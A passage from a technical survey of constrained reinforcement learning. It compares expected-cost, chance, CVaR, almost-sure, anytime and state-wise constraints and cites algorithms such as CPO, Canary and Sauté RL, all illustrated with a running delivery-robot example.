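If $\alpha_c$ is only 0.1, the bound allows the new policy to exceed the budget by 140. But when each step costs at most 1, no policy can have an expected discounted cost above 100, so the bound doesn't exclude any policy. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 at the same $\alpha_c$ would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller. A smaller step would usually reduce $\alpha_c$ too, but this isn't guaranteed, because the trust region limits only the average change across states and $\alpha_c$ depends on the worst state.

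Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never exceeds the budget if training starts within it. They rejected it for practical use because its steps could be tiny when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of the advantages and expected costs, which CPO has to estimate from samples. The evidence that CPO keeps costs near the budget therefore comes from experiments rather than the bound.

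Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep the trust region but replace the budget on expected cost. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold $\ell$. It does so indirectly, using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for $\mu < \ell$,

$$\Pr(\text{total cost} \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}.$$

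To keep the probability below $p$, Canary therefore requires $(1/p - 1)\,\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2$ and $\mu \le \ell$. It estimates the variance by including the running total of cost in the state. If the total so far is $y$, a further cost of $c$ raises its square by $c^2 + 2yc$, so the squared total is a sum of per-step amounts, which the usual methods can predict.

Suppose the delivery robot has $\ell = 10$ and $p = 2\%$. Route B always costs 5, so its variance is zero and it passes Canary's condition. Route C has a mean of only 1, but it fails by a wide margin because its variance is 99. A direct limit on the probability would accept Route C, because the robot falls on only 1% of trips. Canary's condition is stricter than this direct limit, which it replaces, and would reject Route C for any $\ell$ below about 70.

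Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit on the probability of a violation, training each method 30 times per task. They also tested a version of CPO that they adapted to constrain this probability directly, and CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method that limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The table gives the share of training runs whose average violation probability over the second half of training was within the limit, followed by the mean reward.

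| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt: walk on a limited battery | 100%; 81 | 0%; 123 | 0%; 203 |
| PointGoal: reach targets and avoid hazards | 87%; 4.0 | 87%; 6.4 | 0%; 12.1 |
| IcyLake: cross a grid with icy tiles | 87%; 0.67 | 53%; 0.93 | 7%; 0.96 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, though CVaR-CPO was equally reliable on PointGoal and earned more reward there. Canary's caution greatly reduced its reward on EcoAnt, where an unconstrained agent earned 1,321.

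Its theoretical guarantee has the same weakness as CPO's, because the bound has $(1-\gamma_c)^2$ in its denominator, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. The experiments used undiscounted costs, $\gamma_c = 1$, which make the bound infinite. Canary's estimates are also stable under strict limits only if the share of episodes with costs is larger than the permitted probability. Route C has a cost on 1% of trips, below the 2% limit, so the stability result does not cover the staircase. A probability is also an expectation, the average of a yes-or-no outcome, so even a perfectly enforced 2% limit allows an individual trip to end in a fall.

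### Violations that cancel

Most theoretical work adds up violations over the whole of training instead of bounding them after each update. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, there are two ways to measure the total over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{net violation} = \sum_{k=1}^K \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{cumulative excess} = \sum_{k=1}^K \max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

Suppose the expected cost alternates between 0 and 2 and the budget is 1. After an even number $K$ of episodes, the net violation is zero because each safe episode cancels an unsafe one, but the cumulative excess is $K/2$. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) points out that a bound on the cumulative excess also bounds the net violation, but not vice versa.

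The robot with the oscillating Lagrange multiplier behaves the same way. After 1,000 rounds its net violation is 17, all from the first 34 rounds, and it grows no further, so the average violation per round tends to zero. But its cumulative excess is 258.5 and rises by 0.5 every second round.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the standard guarantees for primal-dual algorithms covered only the net violation, in which overly cautious episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. They note that driving too cautiously in the next episode does not make up for having crashed a vehicle into a wall. They attribute this limitation to real oscillation in the algorithms rather than to a weakness in the proofs.

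Many algorithms handle oscillation by returning a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the training policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. In the robot example, this comes close to the optimal coin toss. However, it does not reduce violations during training, and Ding and colleagues object that averages and mixtures hide how far individual policies exceed the budget.

Ding and colleagues address this by making the policy respond more smoothly to the multiplier $\lambda$. One of their methods gives the agent a small bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, and adds a quadratic term that steadies $\lambda$. With this bonus, the delivery robot's odds of choosing Route C over Route A become $e^{(10-\lambda)/\tau}$. The odds are even at $\lambda = 10$, and a slight change in $\lambda$ shifts them slightly instead of switching the route. The multiplier can then settle near 10 and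 the policy near an even split between the two routes. They proved that the latest policy, and not just the average of all policies, converges to an optimal one. Tightening the constraint slightly can also ensure that the last policy stays within the budget.

That proof covers a single constraint and assumes a known environment. Müller and colleagues extended the approach to several constraints and to unknown environments with finitely many states. They gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm proven to keep the cumulative excess growing more slowly than $K$, so the average excess per episode tends to zero. In small test environments, the excess grew this slowly with their algorithm but not with versions that lacked the added terms. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) continues this work with an algorithm whose policy updates have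 regret (total shortfall against the best fixed policy) of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes.

### Keeping every training policy within the budget

A slowly growing excess still permits violations early in training. Avoiding them altogether requires prior information about a safe policy, because without it any policy the agent tries might exceed the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives guarantees for two levels of prior information. If the agent is given a policy strictly within the budget, along with that policy's expected cost, it can avoid violations throughout training with high probability. If it is given only the expected cost of such a policy and not the policy itself, the guarantee weakens to a bounded total violation.

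Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, also start from a known safe policy. Their algorithm makes a choice before each episode:

- If it is still too uncertain about the safe policy's cost, it runs the safe policy and collects more data.
- Otherwise it chooses a new policy, using an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost. Only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget are eligible.

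An algorithm can explore safely by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The delivery robot could begin with Route A. If all that is known about Route C is that a trip costs at most 100 on average, the robot could take it on one trip in 200 and still keep its expected cost at or below 0.5. As it learned that the average is closer to 1, it could raise the share toward one half.

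In the simplified problem that Kitamura and colleagues analyse first, the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Their full algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. Earlier methods achieved similar results by solving linear programs whose size depends on the number of states. The new algorithm avoids this by assuming that rewards, costs and transitions have a linear structure.

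The "episode-wise" guarantee applies to the expected cost of the policy used in each episode, not to what happens in that episode. The authors prefer it to a limit on every step because a drone can safely use a lot of energy for a moment if it does not drain its battery. But a limit on average energy per flight does not stop a particular flight from draining the battery either.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

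Theorists also study how much experience an agent needs to return a good policy, which depends on whether that policy may slightly exceed the budget $d$. Let $J_r^*$ be the highest expected reward within the budget, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small permitted error. *Relaxed feasibility* allows an expected cost of up to $d + \varepsilon$, while *strict feasibility* requires an expected cost of at most $d$. Under both standards, the returned policy must, with high probability, earn an expected reward of at least $J_r^* - \varepsilon$.

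Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that learns only by running episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the following numbers of episodes are enough:

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The *Slater constant* $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the budget:

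$$\zeta = d - \min_\pi J_c(\pi).$$

The relaxed figure matches the best possible rate for unconstrained problems. The strict figure is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, so halving the safety margin $\zeta$ quadruples it.

The margin enters because the agent never knows a policy's cost exactly. To be sure of meeting the budget $d$, it has to aim for a lower one, $d - \Delta$, where $\Delta$ covers the estimation error. Aiming lower sacrifices reward. One way to reduce the optimal policy's cost by $\Delta$ is to follow the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. If rewards are at most 1 per step, this loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in total. Keeping the loss to $\varepsilon/2$ therefore requires

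$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

The agent now has to estimate cost to within about $\zeta\varepsilon/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it increases by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$.

Ding and colleagues show that the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which weights cost against reward, is at most the reward lost by switching from the optimal policy to a strictly safe one, divided by the safe policy's margin. For the robot with a budget of 0.5, this bound is $(15 - 10)/0.5 = 10$, exactly the multiplier at which Routes A and C tie. Lowering the budget by 0.1 reduces the reward by $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. When the margin is small, the multiplier can be very large, and even a slight tightening of the budget may greatly reduce the reward.

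Relaxed feasibility needs less data, but the error it permits can be larger than a small budget. The formulas assume that each step has a cost of at most 1, so a fall must count as 1 instead of 100. The robot's budget of 0.5 then becomes 0.005, and Route C has an expected cost of 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, relaxed feasibility allows an expected cost of 0.015, so the robot can pass the staircase on every trip. Under strict feasibility, the Slater constant is 0.005 and $H^2/\zeta^2$ is one million for a five-step episode.

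Strict feasibility also applies only to the policy returned at the end. Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all the training policies, some of which may exceed the budget on their own.

No algorithm can remove the dependence on $\zeta$ in the worst case. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved that strict feasibility in discounted problems requires at least on the order of $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$ samples in the worst case, even when the agent can query a simulator about any state and action. In their hard examples, a tiny error in the estimated cost makes the optimal policy appear to break the budget, and rejecting it loses a lot of reward. Liu and colleagues note that the limit also applies to learning from episodes, because a simulator can always generate episodes. In *Near-Optimal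 Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) found the same unavoidable factor of $1/\zeta^2$ for tasks that continue indefinitely.

The number of samples known to be sufficient also grows with the number of constraints $m$, in proportion to $m$ under relaxed feasibility and to $m^3$ under strict feasibility (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*).

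The strict guarantee does not apply when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so no policy can have an expected cost below zero, and the Slater constant is zero even if a perfectly safe policy exists. An owner who wants the robot never to fall needs a budget of zero.

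## Limits on the probability, the tail and the certain total of cost

Many owners would accept a delivery robot that scrapes hedges but not one that risks the stairs. A budget on expected total cost cannot enforce this preference, because any budget that permits Route B on every trip, at an average cost of 5, also permits Route C, at an average cost of 1. Other constraints on an episode's total cost $Z$ limit the probability that $Z$ is large, its average over the worst outcomes, or the highest value it can take.

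### Three limits on the total cost of an episode

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold $\ell$:

$$\Pr(Z > \ell) \le \delta.$$

With $\ell = 1$ and $\delta = 1\%$, Route C just satisfies the constraint, because only 1% of its trips have a cost above 1. Route B violates it because every trip has a cost of 5. The constraint limits how often the cost exceeds $\ell$ but not by how much, so it would still permit Route C if a fall had a cost of a million. Raising $\ell$ to 5 and lowering $\delta$ to 0.5% permits Route B and prevents the robot from taking Route C every time, but the robot could still take Route C past the stairs on half its trips and Route B on the rest.

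A *CVaR constraint* limits the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

On Route C, the worst 5% of trips are the 1% that end in a fall and another 4% that have zero cost, so their average cost is $(1 \times 100 + 4 \times 0)/5 = 20$. On Route B, the average cost of the worst 5% is 5. A limit of 5 on this average therefore permits Route B but rules out Route C.

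The integral matters when costs take only a few values. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the 95th percentile, which matches the integral when costs vary continuously. But Route C's 95th percentile is zero and no trip costs less than zero, so this formula averages every trip, returns 1, and would accept Route C. Averaging only the costs strictly above the percentile gives 100. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* uses the integral form, which handles such ties correctly.

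An *almost-sure budget* requires $\Pr(Z \le d) = 1$. With $d = 5$, it permits Route B and forbids Route C. Varying $\alpha$ in CVaR connects this constraint to the expected budget. The CVaR of Route C is its mean cost, 1, at $\alpha = 100\%$ and its maximum cost, 100, at $\alpha = 1\%$ or below. Tangri and Calliess note that for bounded costs, the percentile in the definition of CVaR approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

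The choice between CVaR and an almost-sure budget matters more if the robot may choose its route at random. If it passes the stairs on one trip in four and takes Route A otherwise, it falls on 0.25% of trips. The worst 5% of trips cost $0.25/0.05 = 5$ on average, which meets the CVaR limit, and the average reward of 12.5 is higher than Route B's. The almost-sure budget forbids any chance of passing the stairs, even one trip in a million.

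| Constraint | Route B on every trip | Route C on every trip | Best policy, with random choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 1 | Forbidden | Permitted | Always C | 20 |
| Total above 1 on at most 1% of trips | Forbidden | Permitted | Always C | 20 |
| Worst 5% cost at most 5 on average | Permitted | Forbidden | C on a quarter of trips, otherwise A | 12.5 |
| Total at most 5 with certainty | Permitted | Forbidden | Always B | 12 |

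In practice a tail limit can be hard to meet. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested five standard algorithms for expected budgets on three simulated navigation tasks, with a budget of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average over all episodes, but CPO met it on one task, with a mean cost of 19, and still had a tail average of 139. With methods that penalized the tail directly, increasing the penalty left the robots earning almost no reward, while the tail average stayed far above 25.

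The results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. A CVaR method kept the tail within 25 in every training run on three of the four tasks, and ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lower average budget also succeeded in single runs. The paper suggests that the tail is controllable when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. On one navigation task, for example, only 7% of the CVaR method's episodes were within the budget. This explanation is tentative because the tail was controlled only on walking and running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

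### Risk per step and risk per trip

A chance constraint can also apply to unsafe states instead of total cost. A *per-step* constraint caps the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step separately, while a *joint* constraint caps the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode.

Suppose the risk is 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one violation is

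$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Without independence between steps, the same per-step risk allows almost any joint risk. The joint risk is only 0.1% if the same 0.1% of episodes are unsafe at every step, but it is 100% if no episode is unsafe more than once, because every episode then contains exactly one violation.

Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. A designer can therefore guarantee a joint risk of at most 1% over 1,000 steps by limiting the risk to 0.001% per step. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), control engineers have traditionally handled joint constraints this way. The method doesn't work for tasks that never end, because dividing a 1% risk equally among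 infinitely many steps allows no risk at any step. The paper notes that researchers have studied this case much less.

Another approach is to plan the next few steps jointly, carry out the first and then plan again. Each plan can satisfy the chance constraint, but according to the paper, it is hard to calculate the probability of a violation along the path the system actually follows.

A joint chance constraint can also make deliberate failure optimal. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give a one-step example in which a controller must minimize its average energy use while being safe at least 25% of the time. One action uses no energy and always ends in an unsafe state. The other uses one unit and ends safely half the time. The optimal controller chooses each action with equal probability, which makes it safe exactly 25% of the time,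 although it could be safe 50% of the time by always choosing the second action.

Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The standard controller sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy, and took a long, safe route on the other trips. Their alternative minimizes energy use over safe trips only, since the battery use of a crashed robot hardly matters. Over 1,000 simulated runs, successful trips used 19.7 units of energy instead of 21.8, although unsafe trips could now use a lot of energy. Schmid and colleagues consider the standard objective reasonable when violations are reversible, as when an office reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C, but not when an aircraft crashes.

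### Tracking the remaining budget

An almost-sure budget covers a whole episode, but the agent has to choose one action at a time. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, connect the two by adding the remaining budget $b_t$ to the state:

$$b_0 = d, \qquad b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, this simply subtracts each cost from what is left. Costs are never negative, so once the remaining budget falls below zero it stays there. The total cost is therefore within the budget exactly when

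$$c(s_t,a_t) \le b_t \quad \text{at every step.}$$

With a budget of 5, the remaining budget on Route B runs 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and never becomes negative. A fall on Route C takes the remaining budget from 5 to −95.

Sauté RL then removes the constraint by changing the reward. The agent earns the ordinary reward while $b_t \ge 0$ and receives a penalty of $n$ at each step where $b_t < 0$. This leaves an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can solve it. If $n$ is infinite and the optimal policy has a finite value, that policy meets the budget with probability one and earns the most reward of any policy that does.

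Real algorithms need a finite $n$, which removes the guarantee because enough reward can outweigh a finite penalty. If a fall triggers a single penalty, Route C scores about $20 - 0.01n$ and beats Route B until $n$ reaches 800. If falls were ten times rarer, that threshold would be 8,000. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal value approaches the infinite-penalty value as $n$ grows, but very large penalties disrupt learning. In their double-pendulum task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced violations, while values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new ones.

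#### Why the policy needs this information

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, illustrate the need for memory with two paths that cross inside a hazard. As our own numerical example, suppose a robot with a cost budget of 5 reaches the crossing with an accumulated cost of either 1 or 4. It can leave by a path that adds 1 or a more rewarding path that adds 4. The more rewarding path keeps the robot within budget only if its accumulated cost is 1. A robot that knows only its position must either always take the less rewarding path or sometimes exceed the budget with a total of 8.

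They argue that tracking the remaining budget is often crucial for expected-cost budgets too. That is harder to reconcile with the occupancy-measure result that a memoryless random policy can match any policy's expected reward and cost when reward and cost have the same discount factor. In such cases, tracking the remaining budget may make a good policy easier to learn, but it cannot raise the best achievable expected reward.

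#### Results in simulation

*Sauté RL* applied its method to three standard algorithms on a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30. It trained each version five times and tested each resulting policy on 100 trajectories. None of the Sauté trajectories exceeded the budget, while some from CPO and the Lagrangian methods did. Zero violations in 500 trajectories for each version is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, so the tests cannot establish that the policies are safe with probability one.

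On the double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL performed best overall. Without its remaining-budget variable, it learned a policy that was too cautious and left much of the budget unused. Removing the variable made little difference in the simpler pendulum task, because every trajectory started from nearly the same position and had a similar budget left at each time.

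The designer can also change the budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few trajectories exceeded the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 reduced these violations.

The method did less well in harder environments such as Safety Gym, where a few trajectories exceeded the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* later tried four versions of the same idea on a navigation task with many hazards, and none brought the tail within the budget without the reward collapsing. Adding $b_t$ to the state gives the policy the remaining budget as an input, but the policy still has to learn which actions will use it up.

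Sauté RL also permits violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* tries to reduce them by starting with a strict budget and gradually relaxing it to the intended level. A feedback controller or a second learning algorithm adjusts the budget according to recent costs. Sootla and colleagues still consider it almost impossible to eliminate violations when the agent has to discover the hazards itself.

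#### One penalty for several constraints

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar variable, the cost so far, for several kinds of constraint. Its basic method subtracts $\lambda$ times the total cost from the reward of every trajectory that exceeds the limit. An infinite $\lambda$ enforces the budget almost surely, while a large enough finite value guarantees that the optimal policy meets an expected-cost budget or a chance constraint.

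Such a policy may be much more cautious than necessary. With a limit of 5, the routes score 10, 12 and $20 - \lambda$. For a chance constraint that permits 1% of trips to exceed the limit, their theorem guarantees compliance when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{20 - 12}{0.01 \times 5} = 160.$$

At that value the robot takes Route B and earns 12, although Route C also meets the chance constraint and earns 20. With modified penalties, the optimal policy is also best for some exact risk limit, but that limit depends on $\lambda$, so the designer cannot choose it directly. Jiang and colleagues also use "CVaR" for the expected excess over the limit, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z - 5)]$. On Route C this is 0.95, while the average of the worst 5% is 20.

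### Anytime constraints and the knapsack problem

A car with a full tank must not run dry at any point on its journey, even if it would have passed a filling station later. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this an *anytime constraint*. The running total of cost must stay within the budget $B$ at every step, with probability one:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t} c_k \le B \ \text{ for every } t\Big) = 1.$$

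If costs are never negative, requiring the running total to stay within budget at every step is the same as an almost-sure budget. The two can differ when some costs are negative, as refuelling is when the cost is fuel used. If a car starts with a full 50-litre tank, burning 60 litres and then taking on 30 gives a final total of 30, which is within the 50-litre budget, but the car would run out of fuel before it could refuel.

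McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without access to past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. The agent needs only the current state and the total cost so far, not the full history. It also doesn't need to act randomly. If a policy that meets the constraint chooses at random among several actions, the agent can instead take whichever of them leads to the most reward and still stay within the budget. Under an expected budget, by contrast, the optimal policy may have to choose at random.

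To find the best policy, their algorithm starts with a total cost of zero and lists every combination of state and total that the agent could reach by taking only actions certain to stay within the budget at that step. It then solves an ordinary MDP on these combinations, which also rules out actions that stay within the budget now but lead to a point where every action could exceed it. The number of possible totals can make this difficult. If the agent can accept or decline a cost of 1, then 2, then 4, and so on, $H$ steps can produce $2^H$ totals.

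#### Why exact solutions are hard

Finding an optimal policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, as a special case. In the knapsack problem, a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. This can be written as an MDP with a single state, where at each step the agent either takes the next item, earning its value as reward and incurring its weight as cost, or leaves it. If the budget is the weight limit, an optimal policy gives the best way to pack the knapsack.

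With two budgets, finding even one policy that meets both is NP-hard. Suppose the agent must put each of several items in one of two bags, and each bag can hold half the total weight. A policy can meet both budgets only if the items divide into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether they do is a well-known NP-hard problem. Accepting a lower reward does not avoid this difficulty, because the algorithm must still find a policy that meets both budgets.

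#### Approximating the total

McMahan and Zhu therefore relax the budget slightly. Their algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, which greatly reduces the number of possible totals. Rounding down never rules out a policy that meets the original budget, so the policy the algorithm finds earns at least the optimal reward for that budget. If the unit is $\varepsilon/H$, the rounding errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, so the total cost never exceeds $B + \varepsilon$. The method is efficient when the number of budgets is fixed and the largest single cost is not extremely large.

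Running the algorithm with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$ keeps the actual cost within $B$, but may sacrifice a lot of reward, because the best achievable reward can drop sharply when the budget shrinks slightly. With a budget of exactly 100, even a fall that is certain to happen is acceptable, so the delivery robot takes Route C for a reward of 20. With a budget of 99.9, it has to take Route B for a reward of 12.

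In tests on random knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while an approximation that could exceed the budget by 10% solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. On problems of up to 50 steps, the approximate and strictly safe versions earned similar rewards, even in the trials where they differed most. The large losses possible in theory did not appear in these tests.

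*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that meets a single almost-sure or anytime budget exactly while losing at most $\varepsilon$ of reward. The algorithm searches for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required reward. It rounds rewards instead of costs, so rounding can reduce the reward but cannot make the policy exceed the budget.

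The running time is polynomial when rewards are not too large, but the bound contains $H^7S^5$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ is the number of states. For 100 steps, $H^7$ alone is $10^{14}$. The method does not extend to chance constraints. McMahan notes that even finding a deterministic policy that meets a single chance constraint is NP-hard.

### Converting one constraint into another

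Wachi and colleagues compare constraints by the policies they allow. They call one constraint *transformable* into another if, for every version of the first, some version of the second allows exactly the same policies. A constraint is a *conservative approximation* of another if it allows only some of the policies the other allows. When either relation holds, an algorithm designed for one constraint might also solve problems that involve the other.

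The first conversion, which underlies Sauté RL, turns an almost-sure budget into a limit on the cost of each step, with the remaining budget $b_t$ as the threshold. The threshold varies between trajectories, but the agent can calculate it from costs it has already incurred and include it in the state.

The second conversion is the conservative substitute described earlier, which replaces a joint risk limit of $\delta$ with a budget of $\delta$ on the expected number of unsafe steps. It follows from Boole's inequality:

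$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \sum_t \Pr(s_t \text{ unsafe}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The count of violations must be undiscounted, because discounting gives late violations little weight. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.001% risk of a violation, the bound is 1% and the true risk of at least one violation is 0.995%. The gap is much larger if one mistake leads to many unsafe steps.

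Wachi and colleagues state this theorem for limits on the expected cost at each step, but their proof concerns the total number of unsafe steps. Per-step limits give the same guarantee only if they add up to no more than $\delta$. For example, limits of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps add up to 100%, and a total limit of 100% gives no guarantee.

The third conversion is from an expected budget to limits on expected cost at each step:

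$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[b_t] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Without discounting, the right-hand side is the budget minus the policy's expected cost so far. The condition therefore requires that the running expected total never exceed $d$. This is equivalent to the original budget because costs are never negative. But these thresholds depend on the policy, whereas in the survey's per-step problem they are fixed in advance.

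Fixed thresholds cannot replace them in general. Take a task with two steps and a budget of 1. One policy has a cost of 1 at the first step only, and another has a cost of 1 at the second step only. Both meet the budget, so the threshold at each step must be at least 1 to accept them. But these thresholds also accept a policy with a cost of 1 at both steps, whose total of 2 exceeds the budget. The equivalence thus lets us check a particular policy step by step, but it does not show that an algorithm for fixed per-step limits can solve every problem with an expected budget.

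It also does not make individual steps safe. Suppose the budget is 1 and every fall on Route C happens at the third step. The expected cost and the expected remaining budget at that step are then both 1, so the policy passes.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) replaces the policy-wide average with an allowance $\beta_t$ that the agent carries in its state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the lowest expected future cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ the lowest expected future cost from the next state. The agent may take an action only if $Q(s_t,a_t) \le \beta_t$, and the allowance then becomes

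$$\beta_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) + \frac{\beta_t - Q(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

If nothing is random, this reduces to the Sauté update. When outcomes are random, bad luck increases the allowance, as it did for the robot at the closed gate. If the robot slips beside the stairs and can no longer avoid a fall, the allowance rises to cover the fall, so the robot passes the check at every step, including the one where it falls.

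## Constraints that must hold at every step

A state-wise constraint involves no averages. It applies one limit to each step of each trajectory, whatever happened earlier and however unlikely the trajectory is. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost to the whole transition, from state $s_t$ through action $a_t$ to the next state $s_{t+1}$. A policy meets the constraint if

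$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every transition that can occur under the policy.}$$

If there are several costs, each has its own limit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Releasing it in mid-air even once violates the constraint, no matter how many other releases were safe.

When outcomes vary continuously, as they often do, "every transition that can occur" means that the limit holds with probability one at each step, which is how Wachi and colleagues write it. They also list the constraint $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le w$ at each step, which looks similar but is much weaker because it still averages over trajectories. With $w = 1$, Route C satisfies this weaker constraint because its expected cost is at most 1 at every step, but it violates the state-wise constraint because one possible transition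 has a cost of 100.

| Constraint | Route B | Route C | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 1 | Forbidden | Permitted | Always C | 20 |
| Expected cost at most 1 at each step | Permitted | Permitted | Always C | 20 |
| Cost at most 1 at every step of every trip | Permitted | Forbidden | Always B | 12 |

The state-wise constraint therefore gives the opposite result from the expected budget for both Route B and Route C. Like an almost-sure budget, it also rules out taking the stairs even occasionally.

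### Small harm, repeated

Harm at or just below the threshold can continue indefinitely. Suppose that on a new Route D the robot scrapes the hedge at each of 1,000 steps and earns 13. The total cost is 1,000, ten times the cost of destroying the robot. But no step costs more than 1, so the constraint with $w = 1$ permits Route D, and because 13 is more than 12, the best policy takes it on every trip. A budget of 5 on the total cost would not allow this.

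Whether a manoeuvre meets a per-step damage limit also depends on the length of a step. If scraping does damage at a steady rate, running the robot's controller twice as fast halves the damage per step. A manoeuvre that did 2 units of damage per step now does 1 and complies, although the total damage to the hedge is the same. Limits on pressure, temperature or distance from an obstacle do not have this problem, because the reading at a given moment does not depend on the step length.

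A designer who cares about both single steps and totals can impose a limit on each. Kushwaha and colleagues give a medical example with one limit on each dose and another on the probability of death. Another option is to add the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, and require that the budget never become negative.

### Safe now, certain to crash

A car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

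$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

At 30 m from the wall, the car has hit nothing and its current state violates no constraint, but a crash is certain because it would still reach the wall at 10 m/s under full braking. The driver had to brake at least half a second earlier, when every reading was just as normal. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses emergency braking as a worked example, and notes that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s, the car would need only 10 m to stop.

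The state-wise constraint does cover this case, because it applies to all later steps as well. But a controller that enforces it by checking only whether the present state is acceptable will act too late. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate two sets of states. Let $h(s)$ be a number that is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. A *safe state* is one with $h(s) \le 0$. The *feasible set* contains the states from which some policy can keep the constraint satisfied for ever:

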